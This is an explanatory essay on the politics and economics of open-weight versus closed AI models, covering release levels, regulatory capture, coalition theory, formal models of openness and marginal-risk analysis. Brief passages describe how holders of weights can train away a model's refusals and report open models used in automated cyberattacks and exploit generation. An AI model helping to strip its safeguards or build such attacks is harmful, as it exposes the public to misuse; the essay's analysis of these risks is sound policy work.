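# Political coalitions for and against decentralising advanced AI

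## What open release means and who is fighting over it

Decentralising AI means spreading the ability to run, alter and build on powerful AI models among many independent holders. Companies, governments and campaign groups disagree about how far that should go. Much of the dispute is about who should have a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because whoever has them can run and alter the model. Some want developers to publish the weights of powerful models for anyone to download. Others want access to stay with a few developers, or want models to pass safety tests before release.

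An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, even if its training data and code stay private. Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an example. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through the developer's service.

Closed models are still better, though not by much. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open and closed models by their scores on a common index. The strongest open-weight model available on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro. The first publicly available closed model to reach its score, Claude Fable 5.1, did so 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, trailed by 177 days. The real gap may be wider, since developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Even so, the dispute about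 open release now concerns models only a few months behind frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest general capability available at the time.

### The steps between closed and open

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) called the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy. It built on *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), which set out six levels of access, from models that never leave the company to models that come with everything needed to rebuild them.

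In a staged release, a developer gives progressively larger groups access to a model. Outside auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its faults) often come first, and the developer fixes what they find before admitting the next group. The developer can also give vetted users more access than the public gets. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, gives the example of auditors who receive special access to fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a new purpose.

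Most people know AI models through a paid service. The model runs on computers that the developer controls, and users reach it through a chat application or an API, an interface that lets other software send it requests. The researcher Toby Shevlane called this kind of arrangement "structured access". According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), it appeals to developers because they can enforce their rules, monitor use and cut people off.

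Publishing the weights gives that up. Full open source also includes the training data and code, so that outsiders can study how the model was made and try to reproduce it. Hardly any well-known model qualifies. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Newspapers and politicians still use "open source" for models that only publish their weights. Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, and Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes Stanford computer scientist James Landay on how often people confuse "open weights" with "open source".

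Downloadable weights also come with a licence. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who builds such models, divides the licences into permissive ones, which allow nearly any use, and custom ones, which attach conditions. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open is a custom one. It requires companies with revenue above $20 million a month to have a separate agreement with Meta, and every user to accept a policy on permitted uses (Lambert, 2026, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*). Courts have tested few of these terms, and a licence does little to stop someone who means to ignore it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models although the licence forbade it.

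### What users gain and developers lose

Someone who downloads the weights can run the model on private machines, so medical records or company secrets never reach an outside firm. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than training, and AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* estimates that it takes hours on one high-end chip for a specialised task. Nobody can retire a copy that a user already holds or raise its price. Customers of a closed service lack this protection. When Anthropic retired two Claude models in 2026, every application that relied on them had to switch or stop working. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also lists benefits for people whom the large developers neglect, such as speakers of minority languages and researchers who could never afford to train their own model.

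Publishing a model reduces the developer's control over it. A company that runs its own model can withdraw it, watch how customers use it, and replace it with a corrected version for everyone at once. After publication, it can't count on being able to do any of these. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take down their copies, which stops many casual users, but as Bengio and colleagues point out, a determined person can get the files from someone who saved them. A model on someone else's machine sends no record of its use back to the developer, and a fix reaches only the people who choose to install it.

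Safeguards are weaker too. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a person who holds the weights can train the refusals away. Özcan and colleagues note that well-meaning users sometimes do this by accident while adapting a model for a harmless purpose.

Supporters of open release concede much of this. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with many corporate signatories, accepts that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are very hard to trace or reverse. It responds that attackers will use advanced AI in any case and that defenders need models of comparable strength. The two sides therefore agree on many of the technical facts but disagree about what follows from them. Much of the disagreement concerns marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other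 tools already make possible.

### Three things "decentralising" can mean

People who say they want to decentralise AI may want many users, many developers, or many owners of the computing power that models run on. Open weights increase the number of users most. They also increase the number of developers to some extent, because a small firm can fine-tune a published model into its own product. But Bengio and colleagues estimate that a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so the small firm depends on somebody richer continuing to publish. Meta, for years the company most associated with open weights, released its first closed model in April 2026. Its users had alternatives because other companies were still publishing, including the French developer Mistral, which put its Large 4 model on Hugging Face that October, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases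 open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

Releasing a model's weights does not change who owns the computing power needed to run it. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, and anyone may download them. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), and a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory could hold about 2 per cent of that. According to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot AI recommends running the model on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that do AI calculations. Engineers at the chip maker AMD published instructions for a basic set-up that splits the model eight ways, but even that is far beyond what a household could run. Most people who want to use Kimi K3 will therefore rent time on somebody else's machines, and those machines have few owners. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle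 together held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

Smaller models can run on ordinary computers, often through a free program called llama.cpp. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) examined 7,681 accepted changes to the program's code. Individuals with no company behind them wrote roughly 65 per cent of the changes in the project's first months but about 30 per cent by 2026, as chip makers, other firms and the core team took over more of the work. The paper concludes that running models at home widens participation while control shifts to hardware vendors, the sites that distribute models and the program's core maintainers. This means a chip maker can campaign for many users and developers without wanting more competitors, though a person with a private copy still has the privacy and permanence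 described above.

### The parties

| Actor | Examples | What it sells or seeks |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-model developers | OpenAI, Anthropic | Subscriptions and paid access to models |
| Open-model developers | Moonshot AI, Mistral | Paid hosting, licence fees from large users, wide adoption |
| Chip makers | Nvidia, AMD | Hardware for training and running any model |
| Cloud firms | Amazon, Microsoft | Rented computing power |
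| Application companies and investors | Perplexity, Andreessen Horowitz | Products built on models; cheap supply; returns on start-ups |
| Governments | United States, China, EU members | Security, domestic industry, influence abroad |
| Campaign groups | Future of Life Institute, ATOM Project | Changes in law or public funding |
| Researchers | Ai2, university laboratories | Access to models, grants, publications |

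Many of the organisations belong in more than one row. Amazon rents computing power to Anthropic, publishes a model of its own and signed the July letter. OpenAI sells closed models but has also published smaller open-weight ones. It signed the letter late, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), which counted 235 signatories at the start of August. Trade groups are also hard to place in one row. The Business Software Alliance, which speaks for software companies, has urged US lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, giving lower costs as one reason (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

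Governments have both supported open models and considered restricting them, sometimes in the same month. In July 2026 Xi endorsed open-source AI, while Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) reported that Beijing was apparently considering export limits that would cover open-weight models. In Washington, officials weighed a ban on leading Chinese models. A few weeks later the administration exempted American open models from its new testing guidelines, as Ramkumar (2026) reported for The Wall Street Journal in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes a middle position in which every model, open or closed and from any country, would have to pass safety tests to enter the American market.

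### Timeline

- **2019:** OpenAI releases GPT-2 in stages, with the largest version last.
- **February 2023:** Meta releases LLaMA, the first of its Llama models.
- **August–September 2024:** The EU AI Act enters into force; California's governor vetoes SB 1047, an AI safety bill.
- **January 2025:** The Chinese company DeepSeek releases the weights of R1.
- **August 2025:** OpenAI releases gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.
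- **April 2026:** Meta ships Muse Spark as a closed model.
- **June 2026:** President Trump signs an executive order on testing powerful models before release.
- **24 July 2026:** Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies publish their letter in favour of open weights.
- **27 July 2026:** Moonshot AI releases the weights of Kimi K3.
- **August 2026:** The White House completes testing guidelines that exempt American open models.
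- **October 2026:** Meta releases the weights of Muse Spark Open.
- **November 2026:** Moonshot AI releases the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Sincerity and truth

Both sides appeal to safety. Opponents of open release say that it will let dangerous models reach people whom nobody can stop. The signatories of the July letter say that relying on a few closed models creates a few points of failure, and that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety". Most of the people making these arguments also stand to gain or lose from the outcome. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) says that a ban on Chinese models could "lock in dominance by OpenAI and Anthropic". When leading AI companies opposed such a ban, Fortune (2026) asked whether they were sincere.

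An outsider cannot easily tell a sincere safety argument from a self-interested one by its wording, because sincere and calculating speakers would say much the same thing. The two motives also mix. Lambert lists four reasons why people want open models (commercial advantage, scientific progress, fear of concentrated power, and freedom as a value in itself), and one company or person can hold all four. Somebody who has spent ten years at a closed laboratory may have joined because they already believed in closed models, or may have come to believe in them through working there.

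Knowing why a company makes an argument doesn't settle whether the argument is true. If someone proved that Microsoft backed the letter only to sell more cloud computing, network defenders would still need strong models just as much as before. Likewise, published weights would be no easier to recall if a closed developer had warned about biological weapons purely to hold off cheaper rivals. Outsiders can check claims like these without knowing anyone's motives.

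A company's motives matter more when outsiders can't check its claims. If a company says that tests on an unpublished model revealed a danger, and only the company can run those tests, the public has little to go on except its word. It is reasonable to ask what the company gains if people believe it.

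## What economic theory predicts about who opposes open release

Most of the economic theory that people now apply to open AI models long predates them. Economists developed it to explain why oil refiners, airlines and railways so often asked the government to regulate their industries. It suggests who would oppose open release if everyone acted in their own interest.

### Why an industry may ask for regulation

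George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit rather than to protect the public. Economists now call this regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in that article.

A state can tax people and forbid them to trade, which no company can do. Stigler listed four things an industry might seek from that power: cash, limits on new competitors, fixed prices, and measures that hold back substitutes and promote complements (goods people use together with its own). He thought industries usually prefer limits on new competitors to cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. By his account, import quotas on oil cost American consumers at least $5 billion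 a year, when refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash if they hadn't had to share it with every new refinery.

Stigler tested the theory on trucks, which began to take freight from the railways in the 1920s. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the country, states set looser weight limits where farmers owned more trucks, where the roads were better, and where railways carried freight over long distances and had less to fear from trucks.

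A free open-weight model is a substitute for access to a closed model, as margarine is for butter in one of Stigler's examples. The theory predicts that a company selling such access will want fewer open-weight models and will favour requiring every new developer to obtain a licence.

Stigler argued that consumers don't vote such rules down, even though they outnumber producers, because a rule that costs each voter a little isn't worth any voter's time to study. The industry that gains from the rule, however, will work hard to elect friendly politicians. ProMarket (2021) traces part of this reasoning to the economist Mancur Olson. Everyone in a group benefits from successful lobbying whether or not they helped pay for it, so each member is tempted to let the others pay. A few large producers can overcome this problem more easily than millions of consumers can.

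Large producers are on both sides of the dispute over open models. Closed developers are few and could gain a lot from restrictions. The chip makers and cloud firms on the other side are also few, and Stigler expected an organised opponent to weaken, delay or block a rule. The theory therefore points to a contest between companies in which the people who download the models take little part.

Stigler overstated his claim. A critique published by ProMarket names five core weaknesses, the first being that he "overclaims" in his most famous line. His own evidence was mixed. When he tried to explain when states began to license occupations, more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant. He also found that the biggest firms do not always win. The smallest oil refineries received import quotas worth 11.4 per cent of their daily input, and the largest 3.8 per cent, because small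 firms have more influence in politics than in the market.

The economist Sam Peltzman defends a milder version. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) discusses two examples, American drug approval and the Dodd-Frank banking law of 2010. Both may have made people safer, but both imposed costs that large firms could bear more easily than small ones. An AI safety law could likewise improve safety and still help the largest developers.

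### Raising rivals' costs

A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its competitors enough. Salop and Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large firm cuts its prices until smaller ones give up. The large firm loses money faster than its victims do and may never earn it back. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can benefit immediately, because the rivals produce less and it can then charge more or sell more, even if none of them goes out of business. Salop and Scheffman mention government regulation as one method, and point out that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while being "virtually costless to the predator".

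The rule raises the large firm's average cost, but by weakening its competitors it also raises the price at which the firm could sell its current output. Under their condition, the firm gains if the price rises by more than the cost.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law makes every AI developer spend $30 million a year on tests and paperwork. A large developer sells a billion units of service a year at a profit of $2 each, so the law costs it 3 cents a unit. A small developer earns the same profit per unit but sells only 10 million units, so the law turns its $20 million annual profit into a $10 million loss, and it closes. If half its customers move to the large developer, the large developer gains $10 million a year in profit. It breaks even on the law if three such competitors close, and is $70 million a year better off if ten do.

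A large company that supports an expensive rule may still lose from it, depending on how many small competitors it has. Lawmakers can remove any advantage the rule gives large companies by exempting small firms or paying for their tests.

A law could instead require developers to recall every copy of a dangerous model within a day. A closed developer would only have to switch off its service, but one that had published the weights couldn't comply because it would have no way to reach the copies. A $30 million grant would let the small firm comply with the testing law, but no grant would help an open developer comply with the recall law. Open developers of every size would have to stop publishing weights or leave the market.

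A law requiring tests and a law requiring developers to be able to recall their models should produce different alliances. A rich open developer can afford the tests and might join the large closed developers in supporting them, but it would side with the small open developers against the recall duty. One can't infer a proposer's motive from the duty's effect, because someone who sincerely believes that developers must be able to withdraw a dangerous model would ask for the same law.

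### Bootleggers and Baptists

In the 1970s the economist Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the US government and tried to remove the costly ones. Some businesses were afraid that he would succeed, though he had expected businesses to welcome his efforts.

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) describes laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they objected to drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they shut down legal competitors for a day. Officials were content too because the laws were easy to administer. The term "bootleggers and Baptists" now refers to any coalition in which some people back a rule on moral grounds and others profit from it.

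The Baptists and bootleggers don't have to deceive each other, or even talk. The Baptists make a public case that a politician can repeat to voters, and the bootleggers help pay for the politics. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) argues that lasting regulation of this kind needs both. One of its cases is the protection of the northern spotted owl, which closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging in the early 1990s. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but lumber prices soared and its quarterly earnings rose 81 per cent. The company's gain did not make the environmentalists who had campaigned for the owl any less sincere.

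The investor Marc Andreessen brought the idea of Baptists and bootleggers into the AI debate in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He described people who fear an AI catastrophe as the Baptists. The bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected a cartel of approved companies from start-ups and open-source competition. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying an AI company would need "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people" under such regulation. He expected the bootleggers to win, as he thought the big banks had with Dodd-Frank.

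Andreessen also wrote that some of the Baptists are really bootleggers, because universities, think tanks and campaign groups pay them to warn about AI. This makes the category too broad to be useful, since nearly everyone who works on AI policy is paid by somebody, including opponents of regulation. Yandle used the term for people who profit from the restriction itself, which excludes a researcher whose grant would continue whether or not the law passed.

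The theory also applies to Andreessen's own side. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in start-ups, which benefit from free models and light rules. A coalition against regulation can include both people who care about the freedom to study and modify software and companies that want a cheap supply of it. In *The Precautionary Empire*, the firm accuses advocacy groups of helping to entrench incumbents and says it built its own political programme for this reason. Andreessen conceded that exposing motives isn't enough and that the arguments on both sides deserve an answer on their merits.

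### Why chip makers may want cheap models

Computing power and AI models are complements, like bread and butter, because nobody can run a model without computing power. When models become cheaper, people use them more, and whoever sells or rents out the chips earns more.

Here is an invented example. Each task an AI system performs requires $1 of computing, of which the chip maker keeps 40 cents as profit. The user also pays the developer a fee for the model. Users spend $20 billion a year in total, however many tasks that buys. Developers spend half their fees on chips to train new models, and the chip maker keeps 40 per cent of that as profit too.

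| Model fee per task | Tasks per year | Developers' fees | Chip profit from running models | Chip profit from training | Total chip profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 10 billion | $10 billion | $4.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $6.0 billion |
| $0.25 | 16 billion | $4 billion | $6.4 billion | $0.8 billion | $7.2 billion |
| $0 | 20 billion | $0 | $8.0 billion | $0 | $8.0 billion |

The chip maker gains $2 billion a year when models become free, while the developers lose all their fees. The chip maker's gain depends on how much more people use AI when it gets cheaper. If free models raised use to only 12 billion tasks, it would earn $4.8 billion from running them and nothing from training, less than the $6 billion it earned before. A chip maker whose biggest customers are closed developers, or a cloud firm that owns shares in one, therefore has a reason to be careful about supporting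 open release.

Work on llama.cpp, a program for running AI models on home computers, offers some evidence for the complements argument. Lee and colleagues found that around 800 of the accepted changes to its code concerned Nvidia's chips, about 420 Apple's and about 280 Intel's. Apple and Intel have little or no place in the market for cloud AI chips, so they have good reason to want models that run at home. The counts measure engineering work, not motives, and volunteers did some of that work.

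Developers can use the argument as well. A company that publishes a model gives up fees for the model itself but may sell hosting, advice or advertising around it. Competitors that depend on fees lose more.

### Openness and the race to build advanced AI

Bostrom's argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) concerns a different kind of stake, the chance to influence what happens when AI becomes far more capable than people. If developers publish their source code, algorithms and ideas, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them come close to the front and the race tightens.

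Openness tightens the race to build advanced AI, which makes it harder for the leader to pause. Suppose a developer has built a very powerful system and needs six more months to make it controllable. With a year's lead, it can take the six months. In a close race, a less careful competitor is likely to go ahead during the delay, especially if there are many competitors. The leader also can't adopt safety measures that make its system much slower without falling behind. Bostrom saw both problems as important disadvantages of openness.

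A close race between AI developers makes it less likely that one small group ends up with all the benefits and power. Bostrom took this seriously, but he doubted the further claim that many competing AI systems would keep one another in check, because systems built from the same published code might share the same flaw.

He also asked who gains influence when algorithms are freely available. Computing power then matters more, which favours governments and firms that already have wealth. But openness also helps small groups, because they can add one last idea to a shared stock of knowledge without discovering everything themselves. He could not tell which effect would be larger. Given what it now costs to train a leading model, owning computers looks like a bigger advantage than it did in 2017, at least for anyone who wants to build a new model rather than use an existing one.

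The leading developer has a commercial reason to oppose openness, and Bostrom's argument gives it a safety reason as well. Both reasons depend on having a lead to protect, so neither applies to a developer in third place.

### Two formal models of the decision to open

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, describe a game between a developer with a general-purpose model and a specialist that fine-tunes it for a particular use. A regulator first sets a threshold θ, between 0 and 1, for how open a model must be to count as "open source", and a penalty p for models that fall short. The penalty represents legal duties that open models are exempt from, as they partly are under the EU AI Act. The developer and the specialist then bargain over how to share revenue, the developer chooses how open to make the model (ω, also between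 0 and 1), and the specialist decides how much to improve it.

The developer starts with a model of performance α₀, and the specialist raises this to α₁. Revenue equals α₁. The developer's payoff is:

(εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p

The developer pays p only if its model's openness, ω, is below the threshold θ. A closed developer collects a share δ of the revenue, while an open one gets a smaller reputational reward, ε. Releasing a model costs more the stronger and more open it is, but hosting costs, set by c, fall as users run the model themselves. The specialist can improve an open model more cheaply but must pay to run it. It does best by adding ω(1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω)/2 to the model's performance. With equal revenue shares and c at 0.1, this is 0.175 for a half-open model and almost nothing for a closed one.

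Without regulation, developers of weak models often choose partial openness, because they need the specialist's improvements to have something worth selling. Developers of strong models keep them closed, because they can earn plenty from subscriptions without the specialist's help. Qiu and colleagues note that this matches the market, where closed models lead.

Regulation changes the decision only if the penalty is large enough. The developer opens its model up to the threshold when:

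p > θ(α₀ + (δ − ε − c)α₁)

The developer complies only if the penalty exceeds its cost of complying. For a model with performance 1 that the specialist leaves unchanged, with revenue split equally, ε = 0.15, c = 0.01 and a threshold halfway up the scale, the penalty must exceed 0.67. For a model five times as strong, it must exceed 3.35. A stricter legal definition of "open" also raises the penalty needed. If the definition is strict and the penalty modest, the developer pays the penalty and keeps the model closed, so openness does not increase. If the definition is extremely strict and the penalty extremely high, the developer withdraws the model.

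When the model is weak, a well-chosen rule can leave both the developer and the specialist better off, but when the model is strong, the rule shifts money from the developer to the specialist. The two can then be expected to lobby on opposite sides.

The economic model has only one developer, so it can't represent a trailing developer opening its AI model to hurt the leader. It treats openness as a single number and assumes particular cost curves. It also leaves out harm to the public, so it can explain who wants openness but not whether they should have it.

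*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models competition between two developers. The incumbent chooses how open to make its model and whether to charge a high or low fee. A deployer, such as a company that makes a coding assistant, decides how much effort to put into adapting the model. Then a second developer enters with a low fee, and the deployer chooses whether to switch.

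Openness makes the incumbent's model cheaper to adapt, so the deployer uses it more. But published tools and information also make it cheaper to adapt the newcomer's model later. Switching would cause the deployer to lose the benefit of its experience with the incumbent's model, so it stays if that experience is worth at least as much as the help that the incumbent's openness gives the newcomer.

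The incumbent has three sensible strategies. Under Harvest, it opens fully, charges the high fee and lets the deployer leave. Under Defend, it keeps the high fee but restricts openness so that the deployer stays. Under Dominate, it charges the low fee so that the deployer uses the model heavily and becomes attached to it, so the incumbent can be fairly open without losing the deployer. The table's values come from applying the paper's formulas to the numbers behind one of its charts, where full openness is 1.5.

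| Value of experience | Profit from Harvest | Profit from Defend | Profit from Dominate | Incumbent's choice | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.8 | 6.8 | 5.1 | Harvest | 1.50 |
| 0.20 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 7.2 | Defend | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 7.8 | 8.6 | 9.0 | Dominate | 1.29 |

A company's openness falls sharply and then recovers as its customers become less likely to leave. So a company may publish a great deal either because it expects its customers to leave anyway or because it is confident they will stay.

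A law that requires full openness can backfire. In the last row, the incumbent could no longer keep the deployer under such a law, so it would give up the low fee and switch to Harvest. The deployer's effort would fall from 5.1 to 3.1 in the first period, then rise from 12.9 to 14.1 in the second because the newcomer's model would be easier to adapt. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap" when the early loss to society outweighs the later gain. The trap can disappear if the deployer's experience carries over to the new model. A subsidy for using models can also backfire, by leading the incumbent to raise its fee by more than the subsidy and become less open.

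These results assume that the competing models are about equally capable, that the deployer considers only the current period, and that the newcomer's fee is fixed. They therefore apply more to keeping customers than to leading the field. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Qiu and colleagues account for the danger a released model might pose.

### What should happen if interests decide

| Prediction | Reason | What would count against it |
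|---|---|---|
| Developers with the strongest models keep them closed, and those behind publish theirs | A strong model earns fees without outside help | A leader that publishes its best model with nothing else to sell |
| Chip makers and cloud firms support open models, less so if they depend on a closed developer | Cheap models increase the demand for computing | A chip maker that campaigns for limits on open weights |
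| Closed developers prefer duties that require control over every copy to rules that cost everyone the same | Such duties remove open competitors at little cost to closed ones | A closed developer that helps draft rules open developers can meet |
| Companies that build on other people's models want those models open but keep their own products closed | They gain from cheap supplies and lose from imitation | An application company that publishes its own main product |
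| Companies do most of the lobbying for open models, and ordinary users do little | Each user has too little at stake to organise | A large campaign that users pay for themselves |

The best-known prediction is that leading developers keep their models closed while those behind release theirs openly. Behaviour that fits this prediction is poor evidence about motives, because a developer sincerely worried about misuse would act the same way. The company with the most money to lose from open release is also the one whose release would add the most risk. Publishing the world's most capable model may give criminals something new, whereas publishing one that is a year behind adds little to what they can already download.

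The prediction about chip makers is more useful because a chip maker has as much reason as a software company to fear that open models will help people make biological weapons. If most chip makers support open weights and most sellers of closed models don't, their commercial interests probably explain part of the difference.

### Telling a believer from a profit-seeker

People who oppose open release on principle ("Baptists") and people who profit from restricting it ("bootleggers") can sign the same petition, so we can't tell them apart by their signatures. We might be able to tell them apart by how they act when their beliefs and their financial interests conflict.

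One sign of sincere concern about safety is a willingness to accept costs. Andreessen's advice was to "watch their actions, not their words", and a developer that delays its own product for safety testing has done more than one that publishes an essay about danger. But Salop and Scheffman's condition shows that a company can accept a cost and still profit. The large developer in the example above paid $30 million a year and came out ahead once enough competitors shut down. The relevant measure is therefore the company's cost minus what it gains from its rivals' troubles. A closed developer would bear a net cost if it asked for a rule that delayed only the most powerful models, including its own, and left weaker open models alone.

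The details of a proposal can also hint at its supporters' motives. Yandle observed that bootleggers care about the details of a rule and Baptists more about its principle. Bootleggers wanted the shops shut on Sundays, but they would never have supported a ban on Sunday drinking. His warning signs include rules that prescribe a particular technology instead of a result, and rules that are stricter for newcomers than for existing firms. In AI, one rule might require all models to resist certain kinds of misuse, however they are distributed. Another might require developers to offer powerful models only through a service they monitor. Someone who cares about misuse could support either rule. A closed developer that rejects the first and insists on the second, without explaining why resistance to misuse can't be tested directly, gives others reason to suspect its motives.

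The same check applies to supporters of openness. A chip maker that praises open models but keeps the software for its chips proprietary wants openness in the layer where other companies make money. Lee and colleagues describe hardware firms steering support for open models towards their own proprietary extensions.

A third sign is whether a company keeps its position when its interests change. If it favours open models while it is behind and starts warning about their dangers after taking the lead, profit is an obvious explanation, but its models have also become more capable and perhaps more dangerous. Cases where the company's interests change and the danger doesn't help separate the two explanations. Suppose a developer says that its model is too dangerous to publish, a competitor then releases a better closed model, and the developer publishes its own a month later. The weights are as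 useful to a criminal as before, and only the developer's market position has changed.

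## What tests show about the safety arguments

Both sides rely on claims about what AI models can do and what people do with them. Researchers have tested some of these claims and learned much more about hacking than about biological weapons.

### The arguments and their premises

The safety case against publishing a powerful model runs as follows:

1. Nobody can withdraw a model's weights after the developer publishes them.
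2. People who hold the weights can remove the safeguards through further training.
3. The developer can't see what people do with their own copies.
4. Some models enable people to do serious harm that they couldn't do otherwise.
5. Publishing such a model therefore creates a danger that nobody can reverse, so developers should withhold it.

Even researchers friendly to open release, such as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), accept the first three premises. The paper's co-authors included employees of Hugging Face, Meta and Mozilla AI. They add, however, that companies hosting open models for customers know which models they are running and could watch for abuse. Most users of a model as large as Kimi K3 have to rent machines, so hosts could catch some misuse of the biggest models, but they would miss anything people run on their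 own hardware.

Few people want to restrict harmless models, even though they are just as hard to recall or monitor as dangerous ones. The case for restricting a particular model therefore depends on whether it enables serious harm.

Supporters of open release make three separate safety arguments. The first is that publishing a model's weights exposes more flaws, because outsiders find flaws that developers miss and can look harder when they have the weights. The second is that publication protects people, because attackers will get strong AI whatever developers do, and defenders need equally strong models that they can run privately and adapt. The third is that published alternatives make a widespread failure less likely, because if most institutions rely on a few closed models, one flaw or outage hurts all of them.

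The scrutiny argument has good support. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded them, ran the model on its own servers, and published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) the next month. For the closed American models in the same assessment, CAISI used versions the public can't get, with some safeguards switched off. But finding a flaw in a published model doesn't repair the copies people already have. Kapoor and colleagues also point out that some research, such as tracing where a model's biases come from, requires the training data as well as the weights.

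The argument about dependence rests mostly on analogy. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meltdown and Spectre, security flaws that affected a huge number of computers because so many used chips made by Intel or based on ARM's designs. The idea that AI models could fail together in this way is still conjecture. Open weights might not prevent it because, as Bostrom argued, systems built from the same source can share a flaw.

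### Marginal risk, step by step

Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for working out a release's marginal risk. One of their examples is the use of AI to find weaknesses in software:

1. **Identify the threat and the attackers.** Individual hackers, small groups or governments use a model to search programs for weaknesses they can exploit.
2. **Establish the risk without open models.** Attackers already had fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it breaks, and free toolkits such as Metasploit. They need only one weakness, while defenders have to deal with all of them.
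3. **List the existing defences.** Organisations protect their systems in layers, run the same search tools on their own software and pay people who report weaknesses.
4. **Look for evidence that open models add risk.** In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with an open model. Closed models weren't clearly safer, because honest security staff make the same requests as criminals and a developer can't easily tell them apart.
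5. **Ask how easily defenders could respond.** They could use models too, for example to extend the reach of fuzzers, and they have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. **State the assumptions.** The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that stronger models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

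Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. Using the same steps, they reached a different conclusion about fake sexual images of real people, where open models had already caused clear harm and defences looked weak. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and judged six too incomplete to establish a marginal risk on their own, though not necessarily wrong.

The answer to the fourth step has changed since 2024. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported a test of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, on the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers publish security fixes before users receive them, and a fix can help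 an attacker locate the weakness. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working one-click attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Closed models may well be able to do the same, so the Firefox result doesn't directly measure marginal risk. The difference with an open model is that no one can refuse the request, notice it or close the account. How much that matters depends on how well closed developers do those things. Defenders can also respond, for instance by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them.

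The six steps don't weigh risks against benefits, and they can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. The baseline is also a problem because it rises whenever somebody publishes a stronger model. Suppose, with invented numbers, each new open model raises the share of amateur attackers who succeed by 2 percentage points over the previous one. Every developer can truthfully say its release adds little, yet after ten releases the share is 20 points higher. OpenAI's researchers warned of this pattern in 2025 and advised developers to consider the total risk too.

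### How far behind open models are

The marginal risk of open models depends heavily on how close they are to the frontier. An open model three months behind gives everyone unsupervised access to abilities that only supervised services offered three months earlier.

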